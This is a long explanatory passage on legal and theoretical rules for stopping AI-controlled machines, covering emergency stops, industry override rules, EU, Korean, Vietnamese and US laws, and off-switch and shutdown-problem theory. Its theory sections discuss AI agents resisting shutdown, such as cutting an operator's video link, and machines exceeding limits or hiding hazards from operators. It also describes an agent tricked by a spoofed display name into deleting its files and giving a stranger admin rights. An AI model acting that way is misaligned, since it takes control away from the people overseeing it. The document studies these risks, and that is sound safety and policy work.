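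The standard, as Perez quotes it, also ranks the emergency stop above all other functions. An AI that plans the arm's movements therefore cannot delay the stop to finish handling a parcel. Releasing the button must not restart the arm; restarting requires a separate command. Since the button requires no password or key, in practice anyone who can reach it has the right to stop the arm.

Control Design describes the emergency stop as only a complementary protective measure, because it does not keep people away from the danger. It works only if someone notices the hazard and presses it in time. A stop button therefore cannot replace a limit on a robot arm's speed or force.

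### The refinery rule

A refinery cannot give every passer-by a red button, because an abrupt halt can itself cause a release. California's answer, adopted after a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, separates the worker who notices a danger from the one who decides what to do about it. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* requires employers to guarantee three kinds of authority:

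- Any employee, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious physical harm.
- Any employee may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it shut down all or part of a process.
- The qualified operator in charge may order that shutdown.

A refinery's written procedures must state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and give a qualified operator the authority to carry it out, so the operator doesn't need a manager's permission. A qualified operator is someone whom the employer has designated and who has shown, through a training programme, the ability to perform the job safely. The procedures must also cover restarting after an emergency shutdown, which many AI laws omit.

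Employers must document every shutdown and every recommendation to shut down. These records can show how often operators rejected a warning and how often they stopped a unit without good cause, two figures that accident databases do not contain.

One trained person can stop a unit within minutes, but loosening a limit takes much longer, and no operator may decide alone to run a unit permanently hotter. Under the rule, an operational change outside the established safe limits is a "major change". Before making one, the employer must review how the equipment might deteriorate, analyse the available hazard controls, and record the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who must authorise it.

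The weak point is that a maintenance worker who smells gas can only recommend a shutdown, and the operator who decides whether to order it works for a company that loses money while the unit is idle. The worker still has more influence than under US federal law, which, Perez explains, gives an employee at the scene only the right to refuse work that he reasonably believes could kill or seriously injure him. Authority also achieves little if the person holding it misreads the situation. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, control-room staff received several alarms but attributed them to a familiar drainage problem, and the chemical release killed four workers.

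The Western States Petroleum Association, an industry trade group, sued California over the whole rule in state and federal courts in 2019 and dropped both cases in September 2024 under a settlement, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. The amendments proposed in *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* (2025) keep the wording of the three stop-work authorities but would clarify that employers need not accept the findings of employee representatives in safety reviews. Senate Bill 966 would separately require employers, by April 2027, to adopt procedures guaranteeing the same three authorities, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

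Public authorities are further from the danger and usually slower to act. Perez notes that an American workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court. The American environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to sixty days, when a lawsuit is impracticable. European law is stricter and requires member states to prohibit a major-hazard site from operating if its safety measures are seriously deficient.

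### Who may exceed a limit in an emergency

The refinery operator has a special power to stop operations, whereas pilots, reactor operators and ships' masters may depart from a normally binding rule in an emergency.

Under US aviation regulations (14 CFR 91.3), the pilot in command is the final authority on the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in Part 91 of the regulations, but only as far as the emergency requires. One of those rules is a speed limit of 250 knots below 10,000 feet, so a pilot with smoke in the cabin may fly faster to reach a runway. The pilot must send a written report afterwards if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

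The nuclear rule, 10 CFR 50.54(x), is narrower. It lets a reactor's licensee depart from its licence conditions or technical specifications, which include limits on temperatures and pressures. The licensee may do this only when the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the limits is immediately apparent. Under paragraph (y), a licensed senior operator must approve the action beforehand, though a certified fuel handler may approve it instead at a reactor that has permanently closed. If the action departs from the technical specifications, the licensee must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour.

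At sea, the SOLAS convention on ship safety forbids owners, charterers and anyone else to prevent the master from making a decision they judge necessary to protect life or the marine environment. A ship may depart from the international collision rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. If safety and security requirements conflict, the master must put safety first and may take temporary security measures, but must inform the ship's flag state at once.

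These rules require an immediate need, except for the master's general discretion under SOLAS, which depends on necessity and professional judgement. They name the person who decides, so nobody has to negotiate during the emergency, and they provide for a report to an authority in at least some cases. None of them gives the power to an automatic system.

If trained people repeatedly have to break a limit, the limit is probably wrong. The nuclear regulator can detect this pattern because every departure from the technical specifications must be reported to it, whereas the FAA may receive only the reports it requests.

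Legal permission to override a limit does not make it technically possible to do so. The law may allow an Airbus pilot to depart from a flight rule, but the flight-control software will still enforce its own load limit. Anyone writing an emergency exemption for an AI-controlled machine therefore has to check whether the limit is hard or soft, and whether the person named in the exemption has access to the part of the system that enforces it.

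A similar rule for the parcel company could let the remote operator on duty send the delivery vehicle across a geofence when someone's life is in immediate danger and no route within the limits would work. The operator would have to report the crossing to the fire service and the licensing authority within an hour. The comparison is weakest for the person making the decision. Pilots and ships' masters are aboard, reactor operators are on site, and all of them may lose a licence that took years to earn, whereas a remote operator is in no physical danger and may hold no special licence. This is a reason to license remote operators or to narrow the exemption, for instance to streets that the fire service has confirmed are clear.

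### The EU AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 applies its stop rule to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas and electricity. Under Article 14(4)(e), the provider must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The system must then come to a halt in a safe state, which the Act does not define. If an AI controls a city's traffic lights, switching them all off would probably not count as a safe state. Running the lights on a fixed timetable might, but the provider would have to build that fallback in advance.

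If a deployer has reason to consider that a system may present a risk even when used according to the instructions, Article 26(5) requires it to suspend use without undue delay and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and the deployer has no independent means of finding the risks that remain. The objection is strongest for hidden faults in a model, because a deployer can notice some other faults itself. A water company, for example, can tell that its pumps are behaving strangely without knowing how the AI was trained.

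Under Recital 73 of the EU AI Act, oversight measures should ensure, where appropriate, that the system has built-in operational constraints it cannot override itself. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties. This one supports using a separate runtime monitor rather than a limit written into the model's instructions. It does not settle whether the deployer or an operator may loosen these constraints.

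These articles largely do not apply to the delivery vehicle. The AI Act leaves road vehicles, aircraft, ships' equipment and trains to their own safety laws, and the European Commission only has to take the AI requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Act's stop-button provision therefore does not directly cover many of the machines that could hit someone.

Under the EU's 2024 AI Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as traffic control, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by safety laws. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. On that timetable, deployers cannot yet insist on a stop button under Article 14.

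Once the duties apply, public authorities will still have no power to use the button themselves. They can require a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and can give it up to 15 working days to do so. Companies have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or ten if someone has died. These periods suit a defect found across many installations but are far too long for an emergency, such as a machine pinning someone against a wall.

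Responsibility can also move away from the company with the best technical control. A deployer that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, legally becomes its provider. The original provider must give the new one information and reasonable technical access, but Perez points out that the Act intends these duties for proving conformity. If the original company still runs the model on its servers, the new provider may be legally required to act but unable to stop the model.

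### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, sets specific rules for AI inside machines. It replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027 and covers equipment such as warehouse robots, but not ordinary road vehicles. Annex III covers control systems with "self-evolving behaviour or logic", meaning they can change how they behave, for example through machine learning. Such a system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.

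The regulation gives most of the power to adjust safety limits to the manufacturer, which sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If the warehouse arm learns that it can sort parcels faster by swinging across a walkway, neither the arm nor the shift manager may extend the arm's movement space.

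This goes further than recital 73, which restricts only the AI. But the deployer may have to work with a limit that suits its building poorly. It can ask the manufacturer for a change or make one itself, but a company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's legal duties. A small warehouse operator would probably accept the limit, or its staff would find an unofficial way around it.

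The regulation also limits a remote supervisor of autonomous mobile machinery to stopping the machine, starting it, or moving it to a safe position and into a safe state. The supervisor can do these things only when they can see the working area, directly or by camera, and the protective devices are operating. The supervisor of a driverless forklift therefore cannot let it exceed its speed cap, even briefly, while Germany's technical supervisor can approve a manoeuvre that breaks a traffic rule. The stricter rule makes sense in a warehouse, where a stopped forklift rarely obstructs emergency vehicles.

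### Public powers to halt AI in Korea, Vietnam and the United States

South Korea and Vietnam have given public officials powers that the AI Act does not give them, and a bill before the US Congress would do the same. The table compares them.

| Law | Who may order a halt | When | Who must carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Market surveillance authority, mainly by withdrawal or recall | After finding a risk or a breach | The company responsible for the system |
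| Korea, informatization act | Head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body | Developer, provider or user |
| Vietnam, AI law | The competent state agency | After a serious incident; for older systems, also on a risk of serious harm | Developer and provider |
| US AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a defined incident | Developers of the largest models |

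Article 60 of Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization lets an agency head request an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse. Of the four powers, only this one is designed for imminent harm. But the act names no lead agency. The minister responsible for technology can only recommend that companies build the shutdown function in advance, so an official might order a shutdown from a company that has not built one. Korea's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

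Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help with the repair. The state can require a suspension when necessary, without waiting for the company to fail in its duties. Perez considers this the most complete assignment of duties for stopping AI systems in any national law he examined. The authority can also act on a risk of serious harm from systems that were already running when the law took effect, during a transition period of 12 months, or 18 in health care, education and finance.

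The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 that had not passed by October, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to stop a model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

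Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a model whose training used more than $100 million worth of computing, and that a company that defies an order could pay up to $20 million a day. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the triggers include a loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. A robot that killed one worker would therefore not meet the threshold for deaths.

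The maker of a delivery vehicle would probably be too small for the bill to apply. But the vehicle might depend on a large company's model, and an order to stop that model would affect every vehicle using it, whatever each was doing at the time. The vehicles would need a way to reach a safe state without the model. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider requiring a switch to a backup system or an earlier version. A company could petition for reconsideration within 48 hours and receive a decision within five days, but the order would remain in force meanwhile.

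### Perez's four questions

Perez argues that lawmakers think too much about the switch and too little about the institutions around it. He proposes four questions for any law on stopping: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in that decision.

California's refinery rule specifies what can be shut down, who may do it, on what grounds, and whose observations count. The qualified operator in charge may shut down a process, in whole or in part, because of a process safety hazard, and any employee may recommend a shutdown. The AI Act requires a stop button and lets the overseer and the deployer stop the system, but it describes the necessary evidence only loosely and gives bystanders no part in the decision.

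Most of the AI laws in the survey rely on the regulated company to judge whether a threshold for stopping has been crossed, and that company usually profits from carrying on. Perez finds only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the company's judgement: Korea's trigger for imminent harm and Vietnam's transitional power. As a remedy, he proposes better access to evidence. Deployers would see the provider's test procedures, and reports of serious incidents would go to the provider and the authority at the same time. If a deployer supplied credible evidence, the authority would have to investigate and give a reasoned decision within a set period.

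One survey of forty AI governance instruments found binding stop requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, Vietnam's law, two Korean acts, two Chinese measures and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the requirements in the EU act, Korea's older act and Vietnam's law apply to an AI system in operation. The other four do not. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The voluntary frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for withholding or delaying development or deployment, but not for halting a model that is already running.

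None of the forty fully settles how several companies should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve, or when the system may run again. Coordination is difficult because an AI agent may run on one firm's servers, call another firm's model and act through a third firm's service. If the model provider stops the model, instructions the model has already sent may still take effect. Investigators also need logs, which a sudden power cut can destroy. One of the Chinese measures requires companies to keep records when they stop a service over a major security threat, and the US bill would require preserving the model and its operating data.

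Aviation law has a fuller procedure for returning grounded aircraft to service. When the FAA grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, its emergency order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The FAA lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again. An equivalent order for an AI-controlled fleet would name the software fix, the tests it must pass and the official who may approve the return to service.

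The count of seven depends on what Perez chose to include. He counts Korea's order to end a breach because obeying it may require a company to stop providing its system. He leaves out laws that regulate an older activity in which AI now plays a part, including vehicle codes, so the survey omits California's two-minute deadline for geofencing orders and Germany's technical supervisor. General AI law does have the gap he describes, but some lawmakers have filled part of it by regulating one kind of machine at a time.

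### A stop control for anyone present

Perez proposes two layers of reform. The first is meant to ensure that someone can stop a dangerous system. Each company that controls part of it, such as the model, the servers or the connection to other services, would have to remain able to stop that part and agree on a plan before deployment. A public agency could order an interruption to avert serious and imminent harm. The agency would have to give reasons, limit disruption to other users and set conditions for restarting. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency renewed it.

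The second layer prepares for failed attempts to stop the AI. Hospitals, banks and utilities would have to maintain minimum service without the AI. The law could impose a delay before certain actions become irreversible, and essential records would stay where the AI cannot alter them. For physical equipment, Perez wants a clearly marked manual control that anyone present can use to start a safe stop, without credentials or technical knowledge. It should be non-digital and independent of the AI.

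His example is an AI-controlled oven that overheats while only a child is in the kitchen. The child can see the smoke but has no account that can stop the oven. A manual control would solve this problem at little cost. It would help less with a delivery vehicle travelling at 30 km/h, because nobody on the pavement could reach the button. It could still help someone whose coat is caught in the door, or a police officer who wants to keep a stationary vehicle from moving.

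The obvious objection is that people may misuse the button. A teenager may press it for fun, and a thief may press it to hold the vehicle still. If an accident is again a thousand times as harmful as a delay, the button does more good than harm as long as there are fewer than a thousand needless stops for each accident it prevents. If one needless stop in a thousand causes an equally serious accident, for example because a motorcyclist hits the vehicle from behind, that limit falls to 500. Fines already deter people from misusing the emergency controls on escalators and trains, but they will deter fewer people where no staff are watching. The button should leave the cargo door locked, so that stopping the vehicle does not help anyone to rob it.

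Injuries from abrupt stops are harder to prevent, because the people pressing the button may not know what keeps the machine safe. In July 2013, a locomotive caught fire on an oil train parked above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. No engine was then running to supply the air brakes, and the hand brakes alone were too weak to hold the train. It rolled into the town, derailed and burned, killing 47 people. A delivery vehicle on a hill needs brakes that hold without power, or a well-meaning bystander who switches it off could send it rolling into a crowd.

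The demand for a non-digital control makes this harder to solve. A mechanical switch that cuts the power gives a category 0 stop, which may suit an oven but not a vehicle in a bend. A category 1 stop would slow the vehicle first, but something has to control the braking. A sensible compromise is a small controller, separate from the AI, that brakes the vehicle and then cuts power to the motors. If the controller failed, a timer could still cut that power. The AI could not block this stop, which is the more important condition, although the control would not be strictly non-digital.

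Perez also insists that stop commands be authenticated, because a system that obeys anyone is easy to hijack. He cites an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's. Requiring authentication seems at first to rule out a stop button that anyone can use.

Much of the damage in that case came from commands other than the stop, and the stranger was not present. The two demands are compatible if the law distinguishes between a button on the machine and a message sent from elsewhere. A person at the button can halt one vehicle and is there to see what happens. A forged message could halt a thousand vehicles at once, so vehicles should verify who sent any remote stop message and whether the sender is authorized to stop them. They should apply the same check to every command that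 restarts a vehicle or loosens a limit, including one from a person standing beside it.

Under this arrangement, a firefighter who presses the button on a delivery vehicle may then want to move it away from a hydrant but lack the credentials to do so. A law that adopted Perez's control for vehicles would also need to give emergency responders a verified way to move them, or a brake release and a tow point that work without the company's help.

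## Theory: when a machine should defer, and who should choose its settings

Most of the laws described so far assume that a machine will obey whoever has the right to stop it. Theorists ask when obeying would help a machine achieve its goal, and when obeying would do harm. They call the machine's estimates of odds its "beliefs" and its ranking of options its "preferences". Their models are small enough to work through by hand, which makes it easy to see how much the results depend on the assumptions.

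### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a machine whose goal is to benefit a human, but which is uncertain how much good or harm its action would do. The machine can act immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow the action or switch the machine off.

Suppose the delivery vehicle comes to a row of cones across its lane. Driving past them is worth +10 if a road crew forgot them after finishing work, and −20 if they guard an open trench. The vehicle estimates a 0.6 probability that the cones are harmless, so driving on is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and switching off is worth 0. A remote operator who always judges correctly would let the vehicle pass only when the cones are harmless, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she errs one time in five in either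 direction, deferring is worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The vehicle should defer to her in both cases.

Now suppose that the vehicle has better sensors and puts the probability at 0.95.

| Probability that the cones are harmless | Drive on | Switch off | Defer to a perfect operator | Defer to an operator who errs one time in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |

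When the vehicle is 95% sure that it should continue, it no longer does better by deferring to the fallible operator. Her needless stops lose 1.9 on average (0.95 × 0.2 × 10), while her correct stops prevent an average loss of only 0.8 (0.05 × 0.8 × 20). With these payoffs and her 20% error rate, the vehicle does better by ignoring her once it is more than about 89% sure. At 95%, deferring to her would be better only if she erred less than about one time in ten.

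The size of the possible harm also matters. If driving into the trench counted as −200, driving on would be worth −0.5 even at 95% confidence, while deferring to the same operator would be worth 5.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake. In their formula, someone who wrongly blocks a +10 action one time in five would wrongly allow a −20 action only about one time in 17. With the trench at −20 and confidence at 95%, this raises the value of deferring only to about 7.5, which is still below the 8.5 for driving on.

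They derive a general rule for a machine whose estimate of an action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from deferring is σ² × r − |μ| × c, where r measures how closely the human's decision tracks the action's true value and c is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. If the human presses the switch at random, r is zero and the machine has no reason to defer. As the machine becomes more certain, σ² shrinks and so does the gain from deferring.

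This result depends on three assumptions. First, the machine's estimates must be sound. If the vehicle is 95% sure when the true probability is 60%, it drives on without consulting the operator and gets −2 on average, although deferring would have brought 3.2. Second, waiting must have no downside, which is rarely true in traffic. Third, the human's decision must be the machine's only source of information about its goal. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, a machine might disable its off switch, get the information elsewhere and then decide for itself.

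Designers cannot solve the problem by keeping a machine permanently unsure, because it would then choose badly among its options, and the loss grows with the number of options. According to *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), when the human and the machine have different information, giving more to either can increase or decrease the machine's deference. A parcel company that buys its operators a better camera feed therefore can't assume that a vehicle built on these principles will consult them more often.

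How a machine learns human preferences also affects whether it defers. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, ran 1,000 simulations of a machine that learned from imperfect human choices. The machine never deferred when it kept only a single best estimate of what the human wanted. They add that developers usually make people pick one of two answers even when people cannot rank them. These forced choices are inconsistent, so the machine underestimates how reliable the people are.

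Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that some people should not be able to switch a machine off. In their example, a self-driving car takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and it would be irresponsible to put a big red off switch in front of the child. The example is mainly an argument against an abrupt stop. A button that made the car pull over at the next safe place would let a frightened child end the journey without leaving the car stationary on a motorway.

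### Why the stop belongs outside the AI

A machine that learns from experience may learn from being stopped. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a robot that earns 1 point for carrying a box in from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes in the warehouse. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns only 0.5 points on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although the human only wanted to keep it dry. In the same way, a delivery vehicle that police often stop in one street might learn to avoid that street or the police.

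Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to behave as though nobody would interrupt it again. Some learning methods already have this property. Q-learning rates an action by the best move that could follow it, so a forced stop does not lower the rating. Sarsa, another method, rates an action by the move that actually followed, so forced stops distort the rating, though a simple change corrects this. The proof requires that the stop button sometimes have no effect early in training, so that the agent can go on exploring, which is tolerable in a simulator but not on a public road. Orseau and Armstrong also intend the agent to be interruptible only in ways its designers specify, not by anyone at any time, so their result does little to settle what a bystander may do.

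Safe interruptibility removes a bias in learning, but a machine that plans ahead may still have a reason to avoid a stop it has never experienced. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions.

1. An agent that prefers its stop button to remain unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers a pressed button will try to get it pressed. Suppose the vehicle expects ten more deliveries if it keeps running and none if it is stopped. It puts the chance of a stop at 30%, or at 10% if it cuts the operator's video link. Cutting the link raises its expected deliveries from seven to nine.
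2. An agent that distinguishes between better and worse results will usually have such a preference. Thornley's example is an agent that ranks outcomes from zero to five discovered facts, both for a short run and for a long one. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can lack a preference in at most six.
3. A patient agent will give up something now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. Yet a useful machine has to be patient, because it has to plan.

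Thornley writes only about shutdown, but the reasoning behind the first theorem seems to extend to operating limits. A vehicle that completes more deliveries at 40 km/h than at 30 has a similar reason to keep its operator from lowering its speed limit.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that Thornley leaves out the evidence that a request to stop provides. A dog that wants to eat something foul may still drop it when its owner says so. Likewise, an agent that gives weight to human preferences should treat an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would do harm. This argument shares the reasoning of the off-switch game and also its weakness, since a vehicle that is already 95% sure about the cones may discount the operator's request. Thorstad's main target is the claim that AI systems would resist shutdown even when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe.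 The objection is more convincing there, because a credible warning of catastrophe would outweigh almost any task, while a warning about a trench might not.

Thorstad also criticises the drawbacks of one proposed remedy, training agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. In tests on a simple grid, such agents learned to choose almost at random whether to extend their run, even when a longer run would have let them collect more. A delivery vehicle trained this way might be as likely to let its battery run flat as to recharge it.

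A simpler idea is to give the machine a large penalty for ignoring a stop command. Suppose each delivery adds 1 point to a vehicle's score and ignoring a stop subtracts 100. A vehicle that predicts it can complete 101 more deliveries by carrying on then has a higher expected score if it disobeys. Benavoli and colleagues show that enough tasks will outweigh any fixed penalty. An infinite penalty fails too, because the machine could no longer rank good ways of obeying above bad ones.

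Their solution is lexical priority, which works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first is the same. The machine first compares its options by whether they comply with the stop command, and compares deliveries only among options that tie. No number of parcels can then outweigh the command. The method suits stop commands because their meaning is fairly clear. A machine that gave top priority to a literal reading of "do not kill" could never drive, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident.

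Absolute obedience is safe only if carrying out the order is safe. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the surrounding infrastructure can bring the machine to a safe state, as a qualified pilot can when someone switches off an autopilot. The delivery vehicle would need a controller that can still move it off a level crossing after the AI has shut down. They leave open how engineers would build the ranking into a working AI system.

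All these remedies depend on the AI's training, beliefs or internal rankings, none of which a road inspector can easily check. Some AI models have also resisted shutdown in laboratory tests. Perez concludes that the law should require stops that work without the AI's cooperation, and places them in the conventional program that turns the model's output into action. Whoever controls that program can cut off the model's access to accounts and equipment, whatever the model outputs. On the delivery vehicle, the equivalent is a brake controller separate from the AI.

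An outside stop still depends on someone knowing when to use it. If the operator sees only what the AI reports, the AI can hide the need to brake from her, even if it cannot block the brakes. At least one camera or sensor should therefore send its data directly to the operator.

### Machines that refuse a human command

A guide dog that notices an approaching car will refuse its handler's command to cross the road. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should be able to do the same. A guide robot would have a standing goal, such as keeping its handler safe, and would interpret the handler's command as an immediate goal. It would infer the plan behind the command and check whether that plan conflicts with either goal. If it does, the robot would propose an alternative or ask for clarification, and would override the command only if necessary. It could,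 for instance, suggest another route at the first turn, long before the handler reaches a dangerous crossing.

Guide dogs refuse commands that would lead their handlers into danger, and their example is a good argument for letting a machine refuse to move. Such a refusal is a kind of stop, and a needless stop usually does little harm. German law already requires a driverless vehicle to refuse a manoeuvre that would endanger someone.

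Mirsky also gives examples in which a machine exceeds its own limits. A self-driving car might break a firm speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis, and a warehouse robot might break through a fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The passenger would probably welcome the car's decision, but the car would be disobeying the authority that set the limit, and people outside the car would bear much of the added risk. Driving 10 km at 65 km/h instead of 50 saves less than three minutes and raises the car's kinetic energy by 69%. The car would also have to distinguish a heart attack from a panic attack, or from a late passenger faking an emergency. A conditional exemption that an emergency dispatcher can activate would help the patient without leaving that diagnosis to the car.

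The warehouse fire is a harder case, since there may be no time to ask anyone. But a robot that can break the fence during a fire can also break it when it wrongly detects one. If a warehouse has one such fire in fifty years and the robot wrongly detects one every five years, ten of its eleven breakouts will be mistakes. Whether that is acceptable depends on who is outside the fence.

Sidney Dekker and David Woods warn in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (2024) that automation may act sensibly on a model of the world that doesn't match reality. If it also has the authority to overrule people and gives them little sign of what it is doing, they may not understand the problem in time to correct it. Dekker and Woods draw on aviation, where automatic protections have overruled pilots with fatal results.

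A guide dog can also be wrong to refuse a command, but its handler feels it stop and can let go of the harness. A machine that is allowed to refuse commands should give people similar protection by announcing the refusal, giving its reason and leaving a person able to stop it. It should delay a stop command only if stopping at once would leave it somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing, and then only until it has moved clear.

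### Ethical settings and the prisoner's dilemma

The off-switch game has one human, so it leaves open whose interests a machine should serve when people disagree. Philosophers and lawyers have debated this mainly using examples of a rare kind of crash. In Jason Millar's version, a self-driving car is about to enter a narrow tunnel when a child falls in its path. The car can hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill its passenger.

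Millar argues in *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2015) that the car's user should choose whether it swerves to avoid a child. In his view, an engineer who decides in advance makes a deeply personal moral decision for someone else, much like a doctor who chooses a treatment without asking the patient. The comparison is imperfect because a patient who refuses treatment mainly risks their own life, whereas a passenger who refuses to swerve risks the child's.

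*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by Giuseppe Contissa, Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor, describes a control for making this choice. The passenger uses a dial running from "altruist" through "impartial" to "egoist" to set how much weight the car gives the passenger's life compared with other people's. Suppose swerving carries a 50% risk of killing the passenger, and driving straight on carries an 80% risk of killing a pedestrian. On the impartial setting, the car swerves. If the dial gives the passenger's life more than 1.6 times the weight of the pedestrian's, the car drives straight on.

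The argument for letting passengers set the dial is partly legal. Criminal law may excuse a driver who, in sudden danger, saves their own life by harming someone else. A programmer who made the same choice months earlier, while in no danger, would find it hard to claim that excuse. The dial lets someone whose life is at stake make the decision. But a passenger who sets it before the trip isn't acting in sudden danger either.

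Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller reject personal settings in *Autonomous Cars* (2017). They argue that owners who choose their own settings will end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. For example, suppose that in an unavoidable crash a car can either accept 1 unit of harm to its own occupants or inflict 3 units on the occupants of another car. Anna's car and Ben's car each face this choice once. The table gives the total harm to each household.

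| | Ben's car protects its own occupants | Ben's car minimises total harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna's car protects its own occupants** | Anna 3, Ben 3 | Anna 0, Ben 4 |
| **Anna's car minimises total harm** | Anna 4, Ben 0 | Anna 1, Ben 1 |

Whatever Ben chooses, Anna's household suffers one unit less harm if her car protects its own occupants, and the same holds for Ben. If both choose that setting, each household suffers 3 units instead of the 1 it would suffer if both cars minimised total harm. Neither can fix this alone, so Gogoll and Müller want the state to make the harm-minimising setting mandatory.

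The argument assumes that Anna and Ben are equally likely to be in either position. A pedestrian has no car, so can only be affected by other people's settings. That strengthens the case for a mandatory rule, but for a different reason. The rule would protect someone who had no part in the choice, rather than protect owners from their own incentives. Germany already has a somewhat different mandatory rule for driverless vehicles. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act gives human life the highest priority and forbids weighing one life against another by personal characteristics.

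Crashes that force such a choice are rare, but speed and following distance matter on every journey and help determine whether a car faces the choice. Suppose driving faster saves a driver time worth b but adds 1 unit of risk for that driver and 3 units for others. Each driver gains b − 1 by speeding, whatever the others do. If everyone speeds, each ends up with b − 4, compared with 0 if nobody does.

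The dilemma therefore exists only if b lies between 1 and 4. At b = 2, every driver is tempted to speed, but all are worse off when everyone does, so a mandatory cap helps them all. At b = 5, perhaps on an empty motorway, the cap would leave every driver worse off. Gogoll and Müller's argument applies to speed on some roads but not all. It also suggests that a road authority should set the cap, because an individual driver has no incentive to consider the 3 units that fall on other people.

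Following distance poses a similar problem, except that too much caution also disadvantages other drivers. A driver who leaves a two-second gap at 100 km/h keeps about 56 metres clear, and other cars may cut into that space. This tempts everyone to close up, so a mandatory minimum gap could help them all. But longer gaps reduce the number of cars a lane carries, from 1,800 an hour when cars pass a point every two seconds to 1,200 when they pass every three. Owners could reasonably have some freedom to exceed the minimum gap, but not without limit on a crowded road.

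Millar's case for personal choice is weakest for the delivery vehicle, because nobody is on board. The parcel company has no life at stake and no claim to moral autonomy over the safety of pedestrians. It has good reasons to lower the vehicle's cap in a crowded street, but wanting faster deliveries does not give it the right to raise the cap.

### Liability and the powerless operator

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a work of law and economics, Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Applied to operating limits, this means that the same party should hold the power to change a limit and the liability for its effects. If the two are separated, the party that controls the limit will tend to set it too loosely, and the liable party will pay for accidents it had no power to prevent by changing the limit.

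Suppose low sun dazzles the cameras of a parcel company's fleet and causes an expected €400,000 of harm a year. The provider could correct the software for €50,000. The company could keep its vehicles off the road at those hours for €150,000, or hire enough operators to watch every vehicle for €600,000. The provider should hold the power to change the setting and pay for accidents if it doesn't. If the company were liable instead, it would probably spend the €150,000 unless it could persuade the provider to correct the software.

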